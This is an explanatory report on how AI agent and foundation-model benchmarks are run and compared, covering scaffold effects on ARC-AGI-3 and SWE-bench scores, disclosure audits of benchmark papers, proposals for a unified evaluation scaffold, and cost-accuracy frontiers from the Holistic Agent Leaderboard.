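# Evaluating AI agents and evaluating foundation models: how the methods compare and what would make agent results comparable

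## How foundation models are tested and what changes when a model acts

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that people adapt to many uses. Most of the models relevant here are language models, which take in and produce text. An agent is a foundation model placed in software that lets it act over many steps and feeds the result of each action back to it. The agent might, for instance, run commands on a computer or click through a website. The software is called a scaffold or, in many sources, a harness. Researchers measure both models and agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for deciding success. A score on a set of questions depends mostly on the model, but an agent's score also depends on its scaffold, on the environment (the computer, website or simulated user it acts on), on the time and money the evaluator allows, and on chance.

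GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a set of small puzzle games without instructions. At each step the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it has to infer the rules and the goal from the effects of its moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means that the agent finished every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

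The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post about an earlier model, describes both. The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the record of a game when it grows long, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

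OpenAI had raised this problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. With reasoning retained and old context condensed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

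The choice of setup can also change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, almost eleven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's published results table, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. The table's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, so the Fable figure is probably an adapter score too. If so, the gap between a model's standard and adapter scores is about 17 points for Fable 5.2, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the gap varies this much, no fixed correction would convert standard scores into adapter scores.

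A setting can affect results in one scaffold and hardly matter in another. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while the total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer actions to solve the games. In the Provider Adapter harness, scores at medium effort and above were all between 98.4% and 99.9%, and costs were between $17,000 and $19,000. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure.

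The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers but rejects scaffolds that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different companies makes the comparison less even, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

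The same article compares OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two scores seem to come from different tasks as well as different scaffolds. OpenAI measured its score on the public games, while Opus 5's score quadrupled a previous record of 7.8% that was set on games ARC Prize does not publish.

### A model test, step by step

GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a typical test of a model by itself. The evaluator starts with a fixed list of questions. Ideally, the questions are held out, meaning that they were not in the model's training data and its developers did not use them for tuning, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them without working anything out. A program then inserts each question and its four options into a prompt template, which tells the model how to reply and is the same for every model.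 The evaluator also fixes the sampling settings, especially the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

The model returns one answer per question, and the interaction ends there. A short piece of code searches the reply for a letter from A to D and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of correct answers. It should come with an error bar, a range that indicates how much the score might change with other questions or another attempt. A model that scores 77% on 198 questions, answering each once, has a 95% confidence interval of about six percentage points on either side.

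Two projects illustrate how researchers standardised this procedure. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its work openly, built the LM Evaluation Harness, a library that runs many benchmarks on many models with the same code. An evaluation harness is software that administers tests and collects scores, not the scaffold that surrounds an agent. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University published HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). They ran 30 models on a common set of tests under the same prompting conditions and measured qualities such as robustness as well as accuracy.

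Standardisation remains partial. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, found that four libraries implement GPQA-Diamond in four different ways. The LM Evaluation Harness prompts the model to think step by step and sets the temperature to 0 by default for models it reaches over the internet. OpenAI's simple-evals specifies the exact format of the last line, uses a temperature of 0.5 and changes its opening instructions from model to model. A second OpenAI library, written for its gpt-oss models, defaults to a temperature of 1.0, and Groq's openbench uses yet another combination.

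How much the prompt and temperature affect a score depends on the model and the benchmark. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on 198 questions. Repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much. Developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond also agree with independent runs. Prompt wording therefore matters little for modern reasoning models on a simple benchmark, though Epoch AI adds that this was not always so.

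The services that connect the evaluator to the model caused more trouble. Several companies may host the same openly available model, and Epoch AI found that scores differed between hosts for every model it tried. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty replies or cut them off early. OpenRouter, the service that relayed the requests, did not pass the correct reasoning effort setting to one host, Amazon Bedrock, so three supposedly different levels performed alike. Epoch AI deliberately counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which made the differences larger than they would be in its ordinary testing, where staff clear up errors before publishing a score. An evaluator who skips that step can mistake a fault in a host's service for a weakness in the model.

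Model tests do not always meet the ideal on the other two points either. Many published scores are percentages without error bars. Anyone can download the questions and answers of widely used benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so these are not held-out test sets in the strict sense. Comparisons between agents have these weaknesses and others.

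### An agent run, step by step

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks, each built on a real problem reported in an open-source project. A run is a single attempt by one agent at one task. It begins when the evaluation harness starts an environment, here a container, which is an isolated copy of an operating system with the project's unrepaired code. The scaffold then sends the model a first message with general instructions, the problem report and a description of the available tools, which might be a command line, a file editor and a command for submitting the finished work.

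The model replies with an action, such as a command that searches the code for a function. The scaffold runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which picks its next action. This loop may repeat dozens of times. As the conversation approaches the limit of what the model can take in, the scaffold has to drop old messages, summarise them or rely on notes. That choice can change scores substantially, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The run ends when the model submits its work or reaches a set limit on steps, words or minutes.

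The grader then scores the run. For SWE-bench, the grader is a program that applies the agent's changes to the code and runs a suite of tests, and the run succeeds only if all of them pass. The evaluation harness stores the transcript, which is the full record of actions and results, and starts the next task. The final score is again a mean, the share of tasks the agent solved.

When a model acts, each step depends on the ones before it, whereas a mistake on one question in a question test doesn't affect the next. An unlucky search at step 3 of a run changes what the model reads at step 4 and everything after it, so two runs with identical settings can produce very different results. The scaffold matters for the same reason, since it acts at every step. Epoch AI calls the choice of scaffold the largest single influence on overall agent benchmark performance, and in its figures, changing only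 the scaffold moved one model's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15%.

Testing an agent in an environment creates problems that testing a model on a list of questions does not. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. An agent that can search the web may find the benchmark's own data, so evaluators have to keep a list of blocked sites up to date. Some environments include a second language model, such as the one that plays the customer in tau-bench, a customer service test. Epoch AI notes that the choice of this second model can considerably affect the score. It considers the environment's overall influence moderate, and usually small unless something in the environment is broken or lets agents cheat on many tasks.

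Evaluators also have to decide how many runs to make and how to combine the results. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game as a program and plans with it. They reported a score of about 99% on the public games, which ARC Prize has not verified. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, used the newer Claude Fable 5 to repeat every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. This is a legitimate way to measure what a combination of models can do, but the result is not comparable with one attempt by one model, even on the same games.

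The table lists what an evaluator must keep the same to attribute a difference between two scores to the models.

| Part of the test | Foundation model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Same questions, version and subset | Same tasks, version and subset, with the same starting state |
| Instructions | Prompt template and system message | The same, plus tools and the scaffold's version |
| Model settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, host | The same, plus what the model retains between steps |
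| Environment | None | Container, website or simulated user |
| Stopping rule | Limit on the length of the answer | Limits on steps, text, time and money |
| Grading | Answer key and method of reading the answer | Version of the test program, or the model that judges |
| Attempts | Answers per question and how to average them | Runs per task and how to combine them |

An evaluator who wants to compare whole agents would let the scaffold vary and hold the rest constant. In both cases, the reader needs to know which parts the evaluator held constant.

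### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) examined how often readers can find that out. They had come across two reports of SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which one to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the version of the official scaffold was no longer easy to establish. Their audit, published in May 2026, covers twelve well-known papers that each introduced a benchmark. Eight of the benchmarks test agents. The other four, HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K and MMLU, are static sets of questions or short programming problems.

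The audit has five fields:

- Benchmark identity covers the version of the benchmark, the subset of tasks and the version of the grader.
- Harness specification covers the scaffold and its version, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and the exact environment.
- Inference settings cover the model, the software or service that ran it, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the date. The date matters because companies sometimes attach an old model name to a new model.
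- Cost reporting covers the amount of text processed, the number of tool calls, the time and the price.
- Failure breakdown covers the kinds of failure, with a count for each kind and a link to the tasks concerned.

Each field scores 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, and a paper's score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply to it. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the four static ones 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench, a collection of eight environments, scored highest at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, scored lowest at 0.20 each.

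None of the eight agent papers disclosed what it cost to run the models. The AgentBench paper came closest by reporting a count of model calls, for which the auditor considered giving half a mark but gave zero. Without a cost figure, a reader cannot tell whether a result came from a single attempt or was the best of a thousand.

No agent paper earned full marks for its harness specification either. Seven received 0.5, mainly because they described the scaffold and tools but did not pin the environment. An author can pin it by publishing the container image's digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents. Several projects gave only a tag, a label that the maintainers can later move to a different image.

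In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, the agent average falls slightly, to 0.36, when the harness field is excluded. They suggest that this field, which static benchmarks do not have, lowers the agent average, but the gap comes from the other fields. Static papers scored higher than agent papers on benchmark identity (1.00 vs. 0.56), cost (0.50 vs. 0), and failures (0.62 vs. 0.31), and slightly lower on inference settings.

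The cost comparison is the least reliable of these because the scoring was inconsistent. The MBPP paper got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while the SWE-bench paper also reported training time and got nothing. Without the cost and harness scores, the agent papers average 0.48 and the static ones 0.71, so the difference does not depend on that inconsistency.

A single auditor did all the scoring in one pass, and some of the marks could easily have been different. SWE-bench received half a mark for inference settings, although its paper stated the sampling method and the number of attempts, the two things the written rules require. AgentBench gave much the same information and received a full mark. For the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers, the auditor had only the abstract and the project's public code page. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the audit a pilot, expect that a second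 auditor might change two or three marks, and want a proper study to cover fifty to a hundred papers. They also stress that a low score means information is missing and does not imply that the experiment was badly run.

The choice of papers also limits the result. All twelve introduced a benchmark, and the SWE-bench paper predates most of the scaffolds people now use with it. The audit did not cover the later papers and company announcements where most agent scores appear. Moghadasi and Ghaderi presume that a 2025 paper with a SWE-bench result would do better on the harness field. Some recent reports do give more detail. For example, ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra lists the scaffold, the reasoning effort and the cost in dollars beside each score.

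## The case for comparing models under one fixed scaffold

With fuller disclosure, Moghadasi and Ghaderi would have known how their two SWE-bench Verified reports differed, but not how many of the ten points between the scores came from the scaffold. Supporters of a fixed scaffold want evaluators to run every model in the same one. If only the model changes, they argue, a gap in scores that is too large to be chance must come from the model. Ordinary model testing already aims to change only the model. Vats and Golev (2026) state in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that a comparison between models is valid when they share a scaffold, and otherwise mixes the effects of model and scaffold.

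A fixed scaffold also has practical advantages. Epoch AI warns that evaluators who adapt the scaffold to each model may keep adjusting it until the benchmark score rises. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, avoids AI companies' own coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, because nobody can reproduce a score after the company updates the product.

A fixed scaffold is meant for researchers who want to know whether one model is better than another. Buyers who want the best coding product should compare whole products, and companies can keep improving their scaffolds.

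### The layers between a model and its score

Epoch AI sorts the factors besides the model itself that affect a benchmark score into two groups, benchmark setup and model access. Benchmark setup includes the prompts, sampling settings, scaffold, environment and scoring. Model access includes the API the evaluator uses, any relay service between the evaluator and the host, the company that hosts the model, and the software and hardware that company runs it on. Many of these choices seem harmless individually, but Epoch AI found that together they can make a score differ greatly from the one the developer published.

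The programming interface can affect a model's score, though it is easy to overlook. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators call its models through its newer interface instead of the older one that most services support. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a gain of 23 percentage points on tau-bench from using its own interface. The benchmarks differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but they suggest that using one common interface can lower some models' scores much more than others'.

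The scaffold contains several of these layers, since it sets the prompts and sampling settings and supplies the tools. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11% for GPT-5. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives both figures as percentage points and describes Epoch AI's chart, in which three scaffolds produced scores from about 55% to 72%. We can't tell from these figures whether the prompts, settings or tools mattered, because switching scaffolds changes them all together.

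Both models are now more than a year old. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the SWE-bench (2025) team published its first results for the model that month. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, according to AI Stats' *SWE-bench Multilingual* table. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated. The two figures are therefore evidence about models of late 2025. However, the ARC-AGI-3 results show that setup can still change current models' scores by tens of points.

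Epoch AI advises choosing a scaffold based on the purpose of the test. A standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to find out the most that current AI can do.

### A proposal to standardise five layers

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, first published in February 2026) proposes a common standard based on this reasoning. It identifies five layers outside the model that affect scores.

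| Layer | How it can change a score | What the framework would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Inference settings | One service's content filter blocks a prompt that another accepts | One way of calling every model |
| Prompting and planning | One scaffold's general instructions run to about 200 words, another's to 2,000 | The same general instructions and planning routine |
| Memory | One scaffold drops old messages, another summarises them | One format for the history and one way of managing it |
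| Tool calls | A strict parser rejects a call with a stray comma, a lenient one repairs it | One way of describing tools and reading calls |
| Environment | A web page changes or blocks the agent | A saved version that resets to the same state |

Under the framework, each benchmark would keep its own tasks, tools and instructions, such as a customer service test's rules for how to treat customers. The software that presents the tools to the model, runs the loop and records the results would be the same for all benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues recommend smolagents, an open-source agent library, as the reference scaffold. They also want a shared set of metrics and failure categories, with cost and speed reported alongside correctness.

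A standard like this could soon become outdated, so the proposal includes numbered versions. Evaluators would report the version with every score and would not directly compare scores from different versions. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for computer hardware, already works this way. Revisions would go through public discussion and would have to address documented problems.

Zhu and colleagues compare their framework to a wind tunnel, which holds air speed and temperature constant so that engineers can compare two wings. The analogy explains the framework's purpose well, but it is imperfect because developers train models with particular tools, whereas engineers don't design wings to perform well in one particular tunnel.

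The proposal also has an exception that weakens it. Researchers may use their own scaffolds if they keep the same interface for calling models, handling of tool calls and memory format, and Zhu and colleagues expect the scores to remain directly comparable. These requirements omit prompts and planning routines, although the proposal names them as a source of misleading differences.

The trials in the paper cover only the environment layer. Zhu and colleagues gave an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash three web-search tasks, once on the live web and once with saved copies of the source pages. It completed all three tasks with the saved pages but none on the live web. One task was to name the current head of a British school. On the live web, the school's website blocked every request, and the agent used up its 20 steps. With the saved pages, it answered correctly in eight. In another task, the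 top search result showed an outdated ranking of Chinese billionaires, and the agent repeated the wrong name.

The third task is less convincing. It depended on the home town of a fighter who was born in one town but had become associated with another. The live search favoured his birthplace, while the saved pages favoured the town that the benchmark's answer relied on. The saved pages therefore resolved an ambiguity in the question, which made the task easier as well as more stable. Three chosen examples show that a changing web can cause failures, but not how often it does.

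### UniACE and its trials

That proposal's first author, Pengyu Zhu, also led a much larger test of the idea. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, first published in May 2026) describes a system that runs seven existing benchmarks through one scaffold. It converts each benchmark into instructions, tools and an environment. Every task gets its own copy of the environment, so one run cannot affect the next. The scaffold uses prompts derived from smolagents, carries out tool calls one at a time and allows 20 steps, with the temperature set to 0. Each benchmark keeps its own definition of success. The trials covered 15 models and more than 400,000 runs.

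For two models per benchmark, the team compared its results with the benchmark's original scores. Some of the differences were very large.

| Benchmark and part | Model | Original score | UniACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| tau-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| tau-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| tau²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
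| tau²-bench, telecoms | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

Formatting errors are a fairly clear explanation for the database result. The original test required the model to write its actions as text in a set format, which GPT-3.5-Turbo often got wrong. UniACE's structured tool calls removed most of those errors, so the new score is probably closer to what the model could do with databases.

The tau-bench retail result is harder to accept because GPT-3.5-Turbo overtook GPT-4o, a newer and generally stronger model. After reading transcripts, the team suspects that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. If so, the common scaffold corrected one unfair result and created another. UniACE makes both results reproducible, but that does not show which ordering is right.

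The comparison also changed several things at once, including prompts, memory and the format of tool calls. The grader may have changed too, because UniACE used Gemini-3-Flash for benchmarks that need a language model as a judge. Most of the models in the table are old, and models without training in tool calls are especially sensitive to formats, so the shifts may not be the same size for the models of late 2026.

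UniACE repeated the test of saved web pages on a larger scale. On the web-search part of BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% on the live web and 59.0% with saved pages. Scores rose in all four such comparisons. The team warns against attributing the whole gain to the pages being stable, because it built the saved collection from the benchmarks' own reference sources, which leaves the agent much less to search through. The team claims only that UniACE makes the effects of the scaffold explicit and repeatable, not that it removes them.

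### Why evaluators choose a minimal scaffold

Evaluators of coding models usually choose a much simpler scaffold than smolagents. A common choice is mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench. PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page describes its core as about 100 lines of code. The model's only tool is bash, the standard command line on Linux. Each command runs independently, and the scaffold appends the command and its output to the conversation. The team's earlier SWE-agent, from 2024, had special tools for viewing and editing files, but newer models can do without many of them.

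A simple scaffold helps a comparison because any model that can write text can use it, and a sceptical reader can inspect all of it. It also leaves little to tune and has fewer tools and instructions that might happen to suit a particular company's model. The SWE-bench team runs its leaderboard for comparing models on mini-SWE-agent and says it does not adjust the configuration to raise scores. Vals AI, a company that tests models, likewise gives them only bash. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses a harder benchmark and runs it with Terminus-2, which also works only through the command line.

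A minimal scaffold can still hold a model back. Zhu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on one BFCL question in two scaffolds with the same live search tools. In BFCL's sparse scaffold, the agent gave up after three of its 20 allowed steps and replied that it did not know, using wording the prompt supplied for that case. In UniACE, which adds worked examples and a planning routine, the agent found the answer in five or eight steps, depending on the form of the search results. This is one question, and the scaffolds differed in several ways, but an evaluator who saw only the first result would have underrated the model.

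### Models trained with different tools

The main objection to a fixed scaffold is that no scaffold is neutral. Developers train their models with particular tools and formats, so any shared scaffold will resemble some models' training more than others'. When Brand and Denain (2025) gave every model the same tools in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, some models often failed to call them at all, which ended the run in failure. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in their setup, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

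Newer models can be just as sensitive. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, tested models in four scaffolds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92.3% of tasks at the first attempt in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. The scores of GLM-5.1, an open model, varied by less than one point. Fixing Codex as the scaffold for every model would therefore put Opus 4.8 about 22 points lower relative to GLM-5.1 than fixing Claude Code would.

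Supporters can reply that a handicap does little harm if everyone knows about it and it stays the same from one report to the next. A simple model of the score helps to test this reply. Suppose that a score is the sum of the model's general ability, the scaffold's average effect on all models, and the fit between that model and that scaffold. When two models share a scaffold, its average effect cancels out of the difference between their scores:

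score of A − score of B = (ability of A − ability of B) + (fit of A − fit of B)

Stating the scaffold's name and version lets others reproduce the difference in how well the models fit the scaffold, but does not reduce it. The reply is therefore sound when an evaluator runs the same model twice, or when the models fit the scaffold about equally well.

How often they do is an open question. Vats and Golev found differences of only 0 to 8 percentage points between coding scaffolds for the same model, most of them too small to distinguish from chance. Each scaffold also tended to produce the same kinds of failure regardless of the model, as one would expect if a scaffold affected all models in mostly the same way. In UniACE, by contrast, replies that the scaffold could not read accounted for 37.8% of the failure labels for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16.9% for Gemini-3-Flash. Claw-Eval's scaffold rejected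 only 3.3% of tool calls across 14 models, and several models from other companies had fewer rejections than Anthropic's. That is good evidence against a bias in the call format, but it doesn't establish that every model works equally well with the tools once a call is accepted.

The handicap also changes over time. SWE-bench warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because version 1 read commands from the model's text and version 2 uses structured tool calls. When Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now shows only results from the new version by default. Version numbers prevent false comparisons, but evaluators must rerun old models to get a continuous series. The handicap could change even if the scaffold never did, since a developer could train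 its next model with different tools.

Epoch AI tries to reduce the unfairness by giving every model bash, an editor like the one Anthropic uses and a patch tool like the one OpenAI uses. It has since added new versions of OpenAI's tools for that company's later models. This probably improves the fit, but the scaffold is no longer the same for every model. Claw-Eval instead allows no model-specific code, prompts or retry rules.

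However, a product designed for a model does not always help it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks an agent can complete half the time, based on how long they take humans. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those products with METR's own general scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a simple loop, in 50.7% of resamples of the data. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and rates them, in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

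These results weaken the suspicion that general scaffolds badly underrate models, at least for these two models on METR's tasks. But METR did not use the same general scaffold for both. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using either scaffold for both might have favoured one model. Running each model in both scaffolds would show whether the ranking depends on the scaffold. Epoch AI now publishes some results from Claude Code and Codex alongside those from its own scaffold, so readers can do part of this check themselves.

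## The case for scoring the whole system, with its cost and reliability

Programmers who use Claude Code or Codex get a model together with its scaffold, pay for each attempt and deal with the mistakes. Supporters of system-level testing conclude that evaluators should test the agent people use. A model's score in a minimal shared scaffold predicts a product's performance only to the extent that the two setups are similar. El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that evaluators used to ask how good a model is, and now have to ask whether people can trust a system to behave as intended when conditions change.

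Supporters also argue that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by misnaming folders, which takes seconds to correct, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Although the two are equally accurate, an office would prefer the first.

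### Simple retries against elaborate agents

The argument about cost came first. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton University re-ran three agents with some of the highest published scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each agent adds a procedure to the model. LDB locates the bug by following the program step by step as it runs. Reflexion has the model write down why its solution failed before it tries again. LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions.

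The team compared them with three very simple baselines. HumanEval's problem descriptions include a few example tests, so an agent can check a solution before submitting it. The retry baseline reruns the same model, up to five times, until a solution passes those tests. Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 over the attempts, which makes them more varied. Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

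| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

The figures are averages of five runs through the benchmark. The warming baseline did as well as the best elaborate agent for less than half the money. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored about five points lower. The papers that introduced the elaborate agents did not report cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with any of the three baselines on HumanEval. Extra attempts alone could have produced the gains that many people attributed to reflection and debugging.

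Cost matters even to researchers who don't care about saving money, because an agent can score higher just by making more attempts. The share of problems solved by AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system, rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If a leaderboard ignores cost, an agent can rank higher because more money was spent running it, and readers can mistake that for better design.

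Retrying works unusually well on HumanEval because the agent can use the example tests to decide when to stop. Kapoor and colleagues accept that elaborate methods may help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench. The models in the table are also long out of date, so it is not useful for choosing an agent now.

### How to draw a cost-accuracy frontier

A cost-accuracy frontier, also called a Pareto frontier, shows the best accuracy available at each level of spending. The evaluator plots each agent as a point, with cost along the bottom and accuracy up the side, and removes every agent that another one beats on both. The evaluator then joins the remaining points with straight lines and removes any agent that falls below a line. Users can achieve the results along a line by sending some tasks to one agent and the rest to another, which gives a cost and an accuracy between those of the two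 agents.

Take escalation, a single attempt by GPT-4, and warming. Each costs more than the one before and is more accurate, so none of the three beats another on both counts. But suppose a user sends 76% of tasks, chosen at random, to warming and 24% to escalation:

cost = 0.76 × $2.45 + 0.24 × $0.27 = $1.93

accuracy = 0.76 × 93.2% + 0.24 × 85.0% = 91.2%

The mixture scores higher than a single attempt by GPT-4 (89.6%) at the same cost, so GPT-4 alone is not on the frontier. But the margin is less than three problems out of 164, and a frontier drawn without error bars can easily include or exclude an agent by mistake. Escalation and warming are both on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the user.

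Developers can also consider cost and accuracy together when designing an agent. Kapoor and colleagues used an automated search to find settings and worked examples that would keep an agent accurate with a shorter prompt. On HotPotQA, a test that requires finding several documents to answer one question, the search cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The search cost a few dollars, which the savings covered after about 1,350 questions.

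A cost figure is only useful to a buyer if the test resembles the buyer's use. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, presents all the questions about a book together, so the model processes the book once. Readers would normally ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the whole book again for each. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving the model the whole book with retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and gives the model only those. The two methods were about equally accurate, but retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure and less than a twentieth as much when the questions came one at a time.

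### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Princeton group and its collaborators then applied the argument on a much larger scale. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000 in total. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

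| Field | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Using the web | Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench, GAIA |
| Scientific research | CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench, SciCode |
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified Mini, USACO |
| Customer service | TAU-bench Airline |

The leaderboard, HAL, keeps the model, the scaffold and the benchmark separate in its software. A scaffold only has to provide one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The evaluation harness starts an isolated machine, records every call to the model, counts the tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for) and calculates the price. An evaluator can therefore change one of the three parts without changing the other two. The team cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of machines at once.

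Such comparisons had been rare. For seven of the nine benchmarks, the team found no earlier work that had tested four or more of the team's models in the same scaffold. But the paper lists only one scaffold for five of the benchmarks, so its results on those five compare models without measuring the scaffold's effect.

Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier for only one of nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier most often, for seven benchmarks, partly because it cost only $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. A very cheap agent can be on the frontier even with a low score. A more practical example is ScienceAgentBench, where o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%.

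By contrast, the more recent *SLR-Eval* (2026) tested 23 agents on software design and found that the more expensive ones tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.447 out of 1, at its maximum reasoning effort, but at a lower setting it kept 61% of that score for 10% of the cost.

HAL's best-known finding, as stated in the abstract, is that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The results section supports a weaker claim. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them and improved it in the other 15. Ties count among the 21, so the figure does not show that accuracy fell in most comparisons.

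The experiment also tested only a modest increase in reasoning, since "high" effort for the Claude models meant a budget of 4,096 tokens. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance. On the leaderboard's GAIA results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% without high effort and 70.9% with it, a gap of about six tasks out of 165. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, o4-mini's score rose from 53.1% to 64.8% with more effort, at three times the cost. These results suggest that more reasoning does not reliably improve an agent. The later ARC-AGI-3 results fit this reading, as extra effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score in one scaffold and hardly changed it in another.

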